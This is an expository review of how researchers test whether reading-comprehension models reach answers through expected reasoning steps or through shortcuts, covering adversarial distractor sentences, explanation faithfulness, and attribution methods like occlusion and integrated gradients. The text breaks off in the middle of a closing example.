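# Testing Whether Reading-Comprehension Models Take the Expected Reasoning Steps, Using Post-hoc Explanations

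## Why is a right answer not enough?

A reading-comprehension model is a program that answers questions about a given passage. Researchers usually grade these models only on how often their answers to thousands of questions match the answers people gave. This score doesn't measure how the model reached its answers. To investigate this, some researchers write down the steps a competent reader would need to answer a question, then examine the trained model for signs that its answer depended on the words those steps use.

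*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) gives an example of a question that can be answered correctly without the expected reasoning. A passage introduces Leo Strauss as a political philosopher and classicist. Its next sentence begins "He was born in Germany", and the passage later mentions that *Thoughts on Machiavelli* is a book by Leo Strauss. The question asks where the book's author was born. A careful reader finds the author's name, works out that "he" and "Leo Strauss" refer to the same person (a relation called coreference), and answers "Germany". But a much simpler procedure gives the same answer while ignoring Strauss, his book and the pronoun. A "where" question needs a location, and of the two in the passage, Germany and the United States, "Germany" is closer to the word "born".

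A cue that yields the right answer without the expected steps is a shortcut. If the second sentence read "He was born, decades before he moved to the United States, in Germany", the careful reader would give the same answer as before, but the nearest-location rule would return "the United States". Both procedures give the same answer on the original passage, so they would get the same high grade on a test made up mostly of such passages.

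### How an extractive model picks its answer

Extractive models answer by choosing the start and end of a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage. Much of the early work on them used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the paragraph.

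The standard way of choosing the span comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins question and passage into one sequence with a separator between them. A neural network then turns each token $i$ into a vector $T_i$, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens as well, so the vector for "Germany" can carry information about the question. Training for question answering adds just two more vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. A token's start score is the dot product $S \cdot T_i$ and its end score is $E \cdot T_i$. The span from token $i$ to token $j$ scores

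$$S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \geq i,$$

and the highest-scoring span is the answer. If "Germany" had a start score of 6 and an end score of 7, while "United" had a start score of 4 and "States" an end score of 5, then "Germany" would win by 13 to 9.

During training, a formula called the softmax converts the start scores into probabilities that add up to one, and does the same for the end scores. The training procedure then adjusts the network to raise the probabilities of the correct start and end. This objective includes nothing about pronouns or authors, so the network can use any pattern in the training questions that raises the score of the right token, even if a reader wouldn't recognise it as a reason.

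BERT is an encoder, a network that builds each token's vector from the words on both sides of it. Devlin and colleagues first trained it on books and Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the tokens at random and having the network predict them. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a particular task such as SQuAD. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which come up often in this literature, are close relatives. Most of today's large language models are instead generators. They take the question and passage as a prompt and write an answer one token at a time, with each token depending only on the text before it. The answer need not appear in the passage, and some models write pages of reasoning first. These models have no start and end scores to inspect, though researchers can often still read off the probability of an answer word.

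Two measures dominate the grading of extractive models. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. Take an accepted answer "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model that returns "monsoon trough". Exact match gives zero. For F1, drop "the" and count words: both of the model's two words are in the accepted answer (precision 2/2), and they cover two of its four words (recall 2/4). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

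$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

When a question has several accepted answers, the scorer uses the best match, then averages the scores over all questions. "Germany" gets full marks on both measures, whichever route the model took to reach it.

Judged by their answers alone, models improved quickly. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score on SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 by September 2018.

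### A sentence about Jeff Dean

Doubts about those scores had already been published. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) changed SQuAD paragraphs only by adding one sentence to the end. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer, John Elway, was in the paragraph. They added an irrelevant sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A leading model of the time answered John Elway before the sentence was added and Jeff Dean afterward.

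Jia and Liang produced such sentences mostly with a program. It replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones and some other words with their opposites, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowdworkers fixed the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. In the harsher version of the test, the researchers tried every remaining sentence, up to five per question, and used the one that lowered the model's score the most. The milder version used one sentence at random.

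| Average F1 | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Most harmful added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen published models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because people occasionally make mistakes on any question, and on the harsher test they have up to five chances to make one. With a single random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost nearly 29.

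In the four models Jia and Liang examined closely, when a correct answer turned wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The models were more likely to stay correct when the question shared a run of words with the original paragraph. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Both patterns are what one would expect from systems that match question words and answer types.

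Retraining one model on similar sentences raised its score on the harsher test from 34.8 to 70.4 F1, but the score fell to 39.2 when Jia and Liang changed the set of fake answers and moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject names like Jeff Dean.

### Has the problem gone away?

All sixteen models predate BERT, so their scores are out of date. Later encoders do better, but they still score lower on adversarial examples than on ordinary questions. In Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), ELECTRA-base scored 68.90 exact match on Jia and Liang's examples, against 85.46 on ordinary SQuAD questions. Ordinary edits can also cause errors, not just contrived sentences like those about Champ Bowl XXXIV. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025),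 replacing SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the scores of encoder models, and some of the same errors appeared in large language models.

Testing on questions from a different source may not reveal how much a model relies on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They took several known shortcuts, including the two in the Strauss example, closeness to the question's words and a match between question word and answer type. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's held-out questions into those it can solve and those it cannot, and measured how far a model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second. They used these drops to rank popular extractive models by reliance on shortcuts, then compared that ranking with the rankings other datasets produce. The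 ranking from Natural Questions, a widely used alternative, had almost no agreement with it (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 means the same order), while the ranking from SQuAD's own held-out questions had a correlation of 0.70. Part of the problem is that the datasets share shortcuts, so a shortcut learned from one can also produce right answers on another.

Reliance on shortcuts varies with the training questions as well as the network, and its effect on accuracy can be small. The most robust type of model in that study, a large RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, lost only about 3% of its accuracy on average when a shortcut stopped working. The same network trained on another dataset, TriviaQA, lost about 15%.

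Irrelevant text can also mislead generative models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models from 2025 extra text that resembled the question but did not help to answer it. On two sets of questions that require combining several pieces of text, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. Random documents lowered its score by only two or three points, so the resemblance to the question caused the large drops, much as in 2017. The effect varied considerably between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points on the first set and about twenty on the second.

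The most recent evidence comes from a neighbouring task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test items, which should make most of them unanswerable. On MNLI, an older dataset, seven language models that answer directly kept 36 to 70% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, which was written to fool strong models, the same seven kept 14 to 29%. Because the models might have seen MNLI during training, the researchers also built 368 new items from Wikipedia text too recent for any of them to have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the second sentences, and volunteers checked the labels. The tested models again kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its telltale cues, which suggests that they use shortcuts. An eighth model, Grok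 4.7, reasons before it answers, and it kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38% and 43%). With one such model and 400 items per task, this is only a hint that reasoning models may behave differently.

### Explanations after the fact

Adding distracting sentences or removing nouns can show that something is wrong with a model's procedure, but is less useful for showing what the procedure is. The model that wrongly answered "Jeff Dean" might have matched names, numbers or the word "quarterback", and it might even have resolved every pronoun correctly in the unaltered paragraphs. To find out which words an answer depended on, researchers use post-hoc explanations, which explain a trained model's answer after it is given, without changing the model.

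One common kind of post-hoc explanation gives every word an attribution score, which measures how much that word contributed to the answer. For the Strauss question, "he" and "Leo Strauss" should have high scores. High scores on "where" and "born" and little else would suggest the shortcut. Another kind uses a counterfactual edit, a change to the question or passage that tests whether the answer changes as it should. For example, one could rewrite the passage so that somebody else wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*, and state that person's birthplace. A model that still answers "Germany" did not base its answer on who wrote the book.

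Attribution scores and altered questions work well together. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks in a photograph were. Attribution scores suggested that the model relied on little beyond words like "how" and "bricks", and it also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were.

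The main difficulty with this approach is that an explanation can itself be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model did, and plausible if it looks right to people. For example, a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, might add a comment to each of the first model's answers. For the Strauss question, it might write, "'He' refers to Leo Strauss, who wrote the book, so the answer is Germany." Readers would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful if the first model actually chose the location nearest to "born". Large language models that explain their own answers raise the same concern, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current training favours plausible explanations.

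Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful, since people who could recognise the model's real procedure would not need the explanation. This complicates checking a model against expected steps. If the attribution scores are highest for exactly the words a good reader would use, the scores alone cannot show whether the model used those words or the method tends to highlight words that look sensible.

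The work has to establish what the model should do and whether it does it, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat these as separate questions. People have to decide what the model should do for each type of question, preferably before they see any scores, because almost any highlighted word can be made to look like a reason afterwards. To check whether the model does it, Ray Choudhury and colleagues use both attribution scores and counterfactual edits. The scores are quick to compute but may not be faithful to the model's reasoning. The edits are stronger evidence because they test what changes the answer, but somebody usually has to write them by hand.

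## Which steps should a reader take, and who decides?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote down the expected steps for comparison questions, which involve comparing a property of two things, such as their dates, and coreference questions, which involve working out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to. They assume that a person reads the question first and then looks in the passage for the answer. The person has to interpret the question, link its expressions to expressions in the passage, and then compare the values or resolve the reference.

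### Two worked examples

Their comparison example is "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?" The passage describes *Blind Shaft* as a 2003 film about con artists in the coal mines of northern China and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* as a 1932 pre-Code adventure film.

Interpreting the question means turning it into something like a database query. From "came out" the reader learns that the question is about release dates, and from "earlier" that the smaller date wins. The reader is now looking for the film whose date equals

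$$\min(\text{date of Blind Shaft},\ \text{date of The Mask of Fu Manchu}).$$

The reader then links the question to the passage. The titles are easy to link because they look the same in both. "Came out" is harder because those words never appear in the passage, so the reader has to know that "a 2003 film" gives a release date. Linking produces two pairs, *Blind Shaft* with 2003 and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* with 1932. Finally, the reader compares the years and finds that 1932 is earlier, so the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

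Interpretation matters more here than it seems to. To answer "Who is older?", a reader must choose the smaller of two birth years but the larger of two ages, so a reader that has learned only to associate "older" with small numbers will sometimes be wrong.

In the coreference example, the passage is "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii." The question is "Who was born in Hawaii?" A reader interprets the question as a (person, birthplace) pair with the person missing, (?, Hawaii). Linking "Hawaii" in the question to "Hawaii" in the passage gives (he, Hawaii). Resolving "he" to "Barack Obama" gives (Barack Obama, Hawaii), so the answer is Barack Obama.

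| Step | Relevant words, film question | Relevant words, Hawaii question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | "came out", both titles, "earlier" | "born", "Hawaii" |
| Link question and passage | both titles, "came out", "2003", "1932" | "Hawaii", "born", "he" |
| Compare or resolve | "earlier", "2003", "1932" | "he", "Barack Obama" |

Lists like these let researchers test whether an answer depended more on the listed words than on others. But a question can sometimes be answered without taking the expected steps. Obama is the only person in the passage, so a model that matches "who" with a person's name will be right without using "he". A large language model may also have learned where Obama was born during training. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call the scheme an approximation that is good enough for their data, and say that others could extend it to harder questions or other ways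 of reading.

### What would count as competence?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues think that words like "understanding" are misleading for current systems. They prefer to ask whether a model reaches its answers through valid ways of finding information and drawing inferences. On their definition, a system has human-level competence at a task if and only if

- it performs the task correctly;
- it relies predominantly on information that competent speakers would consider relevant too;
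- it does so consistently when the inputs change in ways that would not trouble competent speakers.

Correct answers alone are too weak a standard, as the Leo Strauss question showed, and the relevance condition excludes shortcuts like the one there. But relying on relevant words isn't enough either, since a model could depend on the right two dates and still pick the wrong one. The consistency condition is needed because a model might have memorised both the answers and the way to find them for a limited set of examples. Somebody who can say which of two people is younger can also say which is "more junior", and a competent model should be able to do the same. A model doesn't have to be perfect to meet these conditions, since people make mistakes too.

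The expected steps specify what the relevance condition requires, and someone has to write them. They may not fit the questions people actually ask, and the people writing the steps may disagree about what they should be.

### Fitting the steps to real questions

The best evidence on both questions comes from *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), which adds explanations of a fixed form to answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset. The annotator picks one sentence of the passage that implies the answer and marks the answer in it. The annotator then pairs each phrase in the question with the phrase in the sentence that refers to the same thing. A program replaces the paired phrases with a variable, which leaves a pattern of entailment, where the statement, if true, answers the question.

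For the question "how many seats in university of michigan stadium", the answer is in the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601." The annotator pairs the stadium's name with "Its", and the program extracts the pattern that a sentence of the form "X's official capacity is ANSWER" answers the question "how many seats in X".

This scheme divides reading differently from that of Ray Choudhury and colleagues. Lamm and colleagues treat matching a pronoun to a name in the question as part of linking, whereas resolving a pronoun is the final operation in the Obama example. The text does not determine which division is right.

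Linking is also much harder in real questions. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe it as largely trivial in their data, because most names look the same in the question and the passage. In a sample of 100 pairs from Lamm and colleagues, only 12% matched exactly, even ignoring capital letters. Sometimes the sentence has no matching phrase. To see that "Grace VanderWaal was announced as the winner on September 14, 2016" answers a question about who won season 11 of *America's Got Talent*, a reader has to supply "of *America's Got Talent* season 11" after "winner". The annotators also record such unstated phrases.

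Of the examples with a correct short answer, 77% fit the format. The rest typically needed more than one sentence. For example, the answer to a question about where a crew filmed *And Then There Were None* is spread over a whole paragraph. The *Blind Shaft* question would not fit the format either, because each date is in its own sentence.

Three of the paper's authors, who designed the format, also did the annotation, and their agreement was moderate. On 100 shared examples, they agreed 73.9% of the time on whether the format applied, meaning whether an example had a valid answer and, if so, a valid explanation. They disagreed much less on how to apply it. When two of them accepted an example, their paired phrases matched with an F1 of 84.1.

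Lamm and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people catch mistakes. They showed 354 people answers to 100 questions, half of them wrong. People judged 67.5% of the answers correctly with only the answer highlighted, 69.7% with its sentence highlighted too, and 70.2% with the linked phrases marked as well. The gain came from people catching more of the wrong answers, but even with the full explanation they caught only about half. The researchers made the highlights by hand to imitate a model that reasons this way, so the experiment supports the format as an aid to checking but is not evidence that any model takes the steps.

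Their own models don't provide that evidence either. Given the correct answer, a trained model recovered the paired phrases with an F1 of 64.6. Training one model on both answers and explanations raised its answer accuracy from 73.4% to 74.5%, although only a small fraction of the questions had explanations. But the model predicted its explanation after the answer, and Lamm and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a causal link between the two. Ray Choudhury and colleagues avoid the need for such training by writing the steps for a type of question themselves and applying post-hoc explanations to models trained only to answer.

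### Longer questions and lists of skills

When the answer depends on several sentences, one can break the question into smaller ones. For the two films, these would be when each came out and which date is earlier. The Strauss example is a bridge question, which requires first finding an intermediate entity that the question doesn't name. Its sub-questions are who wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli* and where that person was born. This kind of decomposition is easy to test because researchers can ask a model each sub-question separately, but the model may answer the full question without working through any of them.

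Sub-questions also leave out the step of working out how the parts of a question fit together. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, give the example of asking who played Sherlock Holmes, starred in *Avengers* and was born in London. The reader has to work out how these conditions fit together before running several searches and checking who satisfies them all.

Rogers and colleagues sort the skills that questions call for into five groups:

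- drawing inferences;
- knowing whether an answer exists and where to look for it;
- interpreting and manipulating the input, which includes coreference and arithmetic;
- building a model of the situation described, including times, places and what people believe;
- combining several steps.

These are five dimensions for describing a question, so one question can involve all of them. For example, if a text says that John wears white and Mary wears black, the comparison question "Who wears darker clothes?" requires knowing what "darker" means and making a deduction, because the text never states the answer.

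Catalogues of this kind need expert labour. The two earlier attempts to compare datasets by skill covered only 50 to 100 examples from each, and Rogers and colleagues cite work in which neither experts nor crowdworkers did well at labelling what type of information a question required. Rogers and colleagues also raise a more basic problem, which is that a model can answer a question correctly without the skill it targets. If a coreference question contains a word that usually goes with the first answer option in the training data, a model could get it right while knowing nothing about coreference. The label "coreference" therefore describes what the question's writer wanted to test, while the skill a model needs depends on the whole dataset as well as the question. The way a model answers the question can change even between two training runs.

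### Must anyone specify steps at all?

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) want test designers to start by deciding what information a reader should get out of a text. They call the number of inference steps behind each piece of information "immaterial", because applications need the information however the system finds it. For stories, they list four kinds: where things are, what happens and in what order, what causes what, and why characters act as they do.

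In one example, Rover the dog runs out the door into the rain, barks when he feels it, and runs back in. A full record of the story includes where Rover is at each point, that he would rather stay dry, that going inside will keep him dry, and that most dogs dislike getting rained on. People rarely think to ask about such obvious facts, so tests made of questions people find interesting tend to miss them.

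Dunietz and colleagues wrote 201 multiple-choice questions of this kind about two stories. XLNet, a language model from 2019, answered 37% correctly, while guessing would get 15% and two people averaged 96%. Each question had at least two versions. When an answer counted only if every version was answered correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the people's to 93%. The scores are too old to show how well current models would do, but rewording the questions is still a useful method.

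Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that a model can extract the right information by a shallow heuristic. Testing the model on reworded versions partly addresses this, since a heuristic tied to particular words will often fail on one of them, but it doesn't catch cues that survive the rewording, such as a sentence's position in the passage. How a model reaches its answer matters for predicting what it will do with unfamiliar text, and researchers can at least use a list of steps to decide where to look. The complaint about coverage still stands, however, because comparing dates and resolving pronouns are a small part of what readers do.

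### Do people read in these steps?

People often don't take the steps expected of a reader. Ray Choudhury and colleagues concede that readers skim to save effort and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students. Love and McKoon (2011), in *Rules of Engagement*, revisit earlier evidence that readers sometimes fail to identify whom a pronoun refers to, even when it is unambiguous. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* describes an eye-tracking experiment that used wrong expressions for things already mentioned, as if a writer called a violin "the cello". When the original mention was in the neighbouring sentence, readers spent longer on the wrong expression and looked back more often. The researchers found no reliable effect when the original mention was several sentences back.

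A question changes how people read, which matters because the three-step scheme assumes that the reader has seen the question first. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, tracked the eyes of people who read a question before its passage. The 800 multiple-choice questions came from English exams in China, and simple word matching did barely better than guessing on them. Readers spent more time on words relevant to the question, mainly by returning to them after the first pass. People who read the passages without a question showed no such effect. These results fit the idea that people given a question read to find something. But the effect was weaker in native English speakers than in Chinese students, so eye tracking revealed less about the steps of the more fluent readers.

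Zou and colleagues then compared reading times with the attention weights of BERT and two related models. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how much each word contributes to the network's representation of the text, and each of these models has 144 of them per word. Predictions from a regression on these weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with how long people looked at each word, compared with about 0.2 for word matching. The 0.5 is partly a result of fitting the mix of weights to the human data, since a plain average of the weights reached only 0.3. Untrained networks with random weights also reached about 0.3 in the regression.

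An earlier comparison suggests that a model needn't resemble people to do well. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of 23 native English speakers as they read film plots and answered questions. Let $H(w)$ be the share of people's gaze on word $w$ and $M(w)$ the share of a model's attention. The researchers measured the difference between the two as

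$$D(H \,\|\, M) = \sum_w H(w)\,\log\frac{H(w)}{M(w)},$$

which is zero when the shares are identical. In a text of two words, if people divide their gaze 80 to 20 and the model divides its attention equally, the difference is about 0.19.

| Model type | Accuracy | Rank correlation of difference from people with number of correct models |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (older network type) | 84.4% | −0.73 |
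| CNN (older network type) | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

For the two older types, more models answered correctly on the texts where their attention was closer to people's. For XLNet there was no clear relation, but this result is weak. Sood and colleagues chose the texts by how the older models did on them, and the XLNet models answered correctly on almost all of them, so their accuracy varied little. There is firmer evidence that the LSTM models' attention was significantly closer to people's than XLNet's, although XLNet was the most accurate.

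Eye movements are also hard to interpret as reasoning steps. Sood and colleagues found that people looked only briefly at pronouns and concluded that readers resolved pronouns easily, but people who didn't resolve them might look just as briefly. Later comparisons have not settled much. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) describes their findings as varied, and *Through the Looking Glass* includes a warning that a similar spread of attention doesn't imply the same mechanism.

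The steps are therefore poorly supported as a description of how people read, but they make more sense as a description of what an answer depends on. Lamm and colleagues defend their own format this way, arguing that if the phrases did not refer to the same thing, the sentence would no longer answer the question. Similarly, whatever order people read in, they cannot tell from the passage which film is earlier without some information about when each was made.

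### Valid routes that are not on the list

A reader can tell that *The Mask of Fu Manchu* is older than a film from 2003 without looking at "1932". The passage also calls it a "pre-Code" film, and a reader who knows the term will know that it was made before Hollywood studios began strictly enforcing their censorship code in 1934. But "pre-Code" isn't among the relevant words, so a model that relied on it would appear to have skipped a step.

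Ray Choudhury and colleagues allow for such cases. They argue that a model may use patterns people don't know about, so long as a competent reader would recognise them as relevant afterwards. For example, if a system that predicts patients' health used an unknown interaction between drugs, experts would accept this as a discovery, but they would not accept predictions based on the release dates of Marvel films.

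This is a sensible reply, but it makes the standard depend on who is judging and how much they find out first. A film historian would accept "pre-Code", while a reader who had never heard the term might dismiss it as noise. Doctors would have no reason to accept an unknown drug interaction until somebody had tested it, and until then it might look as arbitrary as a film's release date. The definition also sets no threshold for "predominantly", so it doesn't settle the case of a model that relies partly on the dates and partly on the order of the titles.

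Judges can disagree systematically. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) had people choose an answer and mark the words that supported it, then compared six groups defined by age and ethnicity. The groups differed in which words they marked. The paper also used two explanation methods to estimate which words mattered most to 16 language models, and these best matched the words marked by older and white participants. The tasks were judging whether a text was positive or negative and answering common-sense questions, which leave more room for opinion than a question about two release dates. Questions about why a character did something would probably produce more of this disagreement.

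Testing relevance makes it less a matter of opinion. Zou and colleagues had people mark up to five key words in each passage, then had somebody else try to answer the question from those words alone. The second person succeeded 75.9% of the time on questions about details and 67.6% on questions about the passage as a whole. Researchers could run the same test on the words that an explanation method highlights. Success would show that the words are sufficient for a person, but human judgement cannot establish whether the model used them, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

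## How do explanation methods score the words a model used?

Researchers have to experiment on a model to find out which words it used. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use two methods. Occlusion hides a word and measures how much the output changes. Integrated gradients starts from an uninformative input, gradually turns it into the real one, and adds up each word's effect along the way. Both methods give every word an attribution score, but the scores mean different things, and in some very simple cases they disagree completely.

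### Occlusion

Let $F(x)$ be the number to explain, such as the probability that a model gives to its answer when the input is $x$. Occlusion replaces token $i$ with a neutral token, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced}).$$

For example, a model asked whether *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out earlier might give its correct answer a probability of 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.50 when "earlier" is hidden, then "earlier" scores 0.40, the size of the drop. If hiding "northern" leaves the probability at 0.89, "northern" scores 0.01. A negative score means that the answer became more likely when the word was hidden. Scoring every token in a 128-token input takes 129 runs, one on the original input and one with each token hidden.

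The model must be able to process the neutral token. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the mask token, which replaced hidden words in BERT's early training. Generative models usually have no such token. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) instead use the padding token, which normally fills empty space.

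Either way, the model has to read a text with a word missing. No one would ask "Which film came out [blank], Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?", and it is unclear how even a good reader should answer. The output may change because the model relied on the missing word, or because it has rarely seen input like this.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Words cannot change by small amounts, but a network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by any amount.

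The simplest method scores each word by the size of its gradient at the real input, but this can miss words the model used. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, a confident reading-comprehension model's probability can be so close to 1 that small changes to any word hardly affect it.

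Their solution is to collect gradients along a whole path. It begins at a baseline $x'$, an input that carries no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$. The score of input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

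The scores always add up in this way:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient times the distance that input travels. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the total change in the output, and each input's share of that total is its score. If a model's probability for its answer is 0.05 at the baseline and 0.90 at the real input, the scores sum to 0.85, whereas occlusion scores have no fixed total.

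A program approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is too far from that value.

They also justify integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution method should have. For example, two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same scores, and an input that never affects the output should get zero. They took this approach because tests on real networks could not separate the attribution method's faults from the network's. Integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that has all the listed properties. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the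 class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore don't show that a straight line from a baseline is the right way to divide credit among words.

### What to compare with

Integrated gradients gives each word an attribution score relative to a baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline for images and suggest all-zero embeddings for text, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use mask tokens, and Sun and colleagues use padding.

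The baseline can also keep part of the input unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues, who studied the question about the white bricks, emptied the question but kept the accompanying picture, table or passage, so their scores divide up only what the question contributed. Some models gave the same answer to the empty question as to the real one. Mudrakarta and colleagues left out such cases in their study of pictures, because scores that explain a change in the output are of little use when the answer hasn't changed. For a study of shortcuts, though, these may be the most interesting cases, since the model didn't need the question to reach its answer.

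Another problem is that the points between the baseline and the real input don't correspond to words. For example, the point halfway between a mask token and "1932" is just a list of numbers. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) mention this as a common concern about using the method on language in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. Occlusion gives the model odd texts, but they consist of real tokens.

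### Start scores, end scores and long vectors

Extractive models score the start and end of an answer separately, so each input word gets two attribution scores, one for its effect on the chosen start and one for its effect on the chosen end. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use only the start score. When they averaged the two scores for occlusion on 100 comparison questions, the ranking of the words was very similar to the ranking from the start score alone.

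Scoring words only by their effect on where the model starts its answer can miss words that matter. Suppose a passage contains the words "born in May 1957". The answers to "When was he born?" and "In which month was he born?" both start at "May" and differ only in where they end. The word "month" could decide the answer and still get a low score.

Integrated gradients also requires researchers to choose how to combine many scores into one for each token. The formula scores every number in the token's embedding, and the smaller standard version of BERT has 768 of these per token.

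One option is to add them up. This is the same as taking the dot product of the token's path, from baseline embedding $e'_i$ to real embedding $e_i$, with the average gradient $\bar{g}_i$ along it:

$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \bar{g}_i .$$

The other options measure the size of the list of scores. The L1 norm adds up the scores after dropping their minus signs, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The choice can reverse the order of two words, as in this example with three numbers per token:

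| Scores within the token | Sum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

By the sum, the token in the bottom row matters twice as much as the other. By either norm, it matters much less.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose the L2 norm after a test in which they randomly split each example's tokens into two groups and checked whether one group had a significantly higher average score. At their significance threshold, this should happen by chance about 5% of the time. It happened in 5.2 to 7.3% of cases with the L2 norm and in 11.3 to 28.9% with the other two options. Occlusion, which already gives one number per token, had a rate of 5.6 to 8.2%.

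This is a good reason to avoid the other two options when comparing groups of words, but it doesn't show that the L2 norm ranks the right words highest. The norm is also never negative, so a word that pushed the model strongly away from its answer looks the same as one that pushed strongly towards it, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

### LIME and SHAP

Two other widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, also hide words, but many at a time. They run the model on many copies of the input, each missing a different combination of words, and fit a simple formula that predicts the output by adding up the weights of the words still present. Each word's weight is its attribution score.

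The methods differ mainly in how much weight each copy gets in the fitting. LIME uses a rule of thumb that favours copies close to the original. SHAP weights the copies so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a joint payoff fairly. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time to an empty input. Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so programs rely on approximations.

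### Two pieces of evidence

A small example shows what these scores can miss. Suppose a passage contains two pieces of evidence. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first is present and 0 if absent, and define $x_2$ the same way for the second. The output $F$ is 1 if the model gives its answer and 0 if it doesn't.

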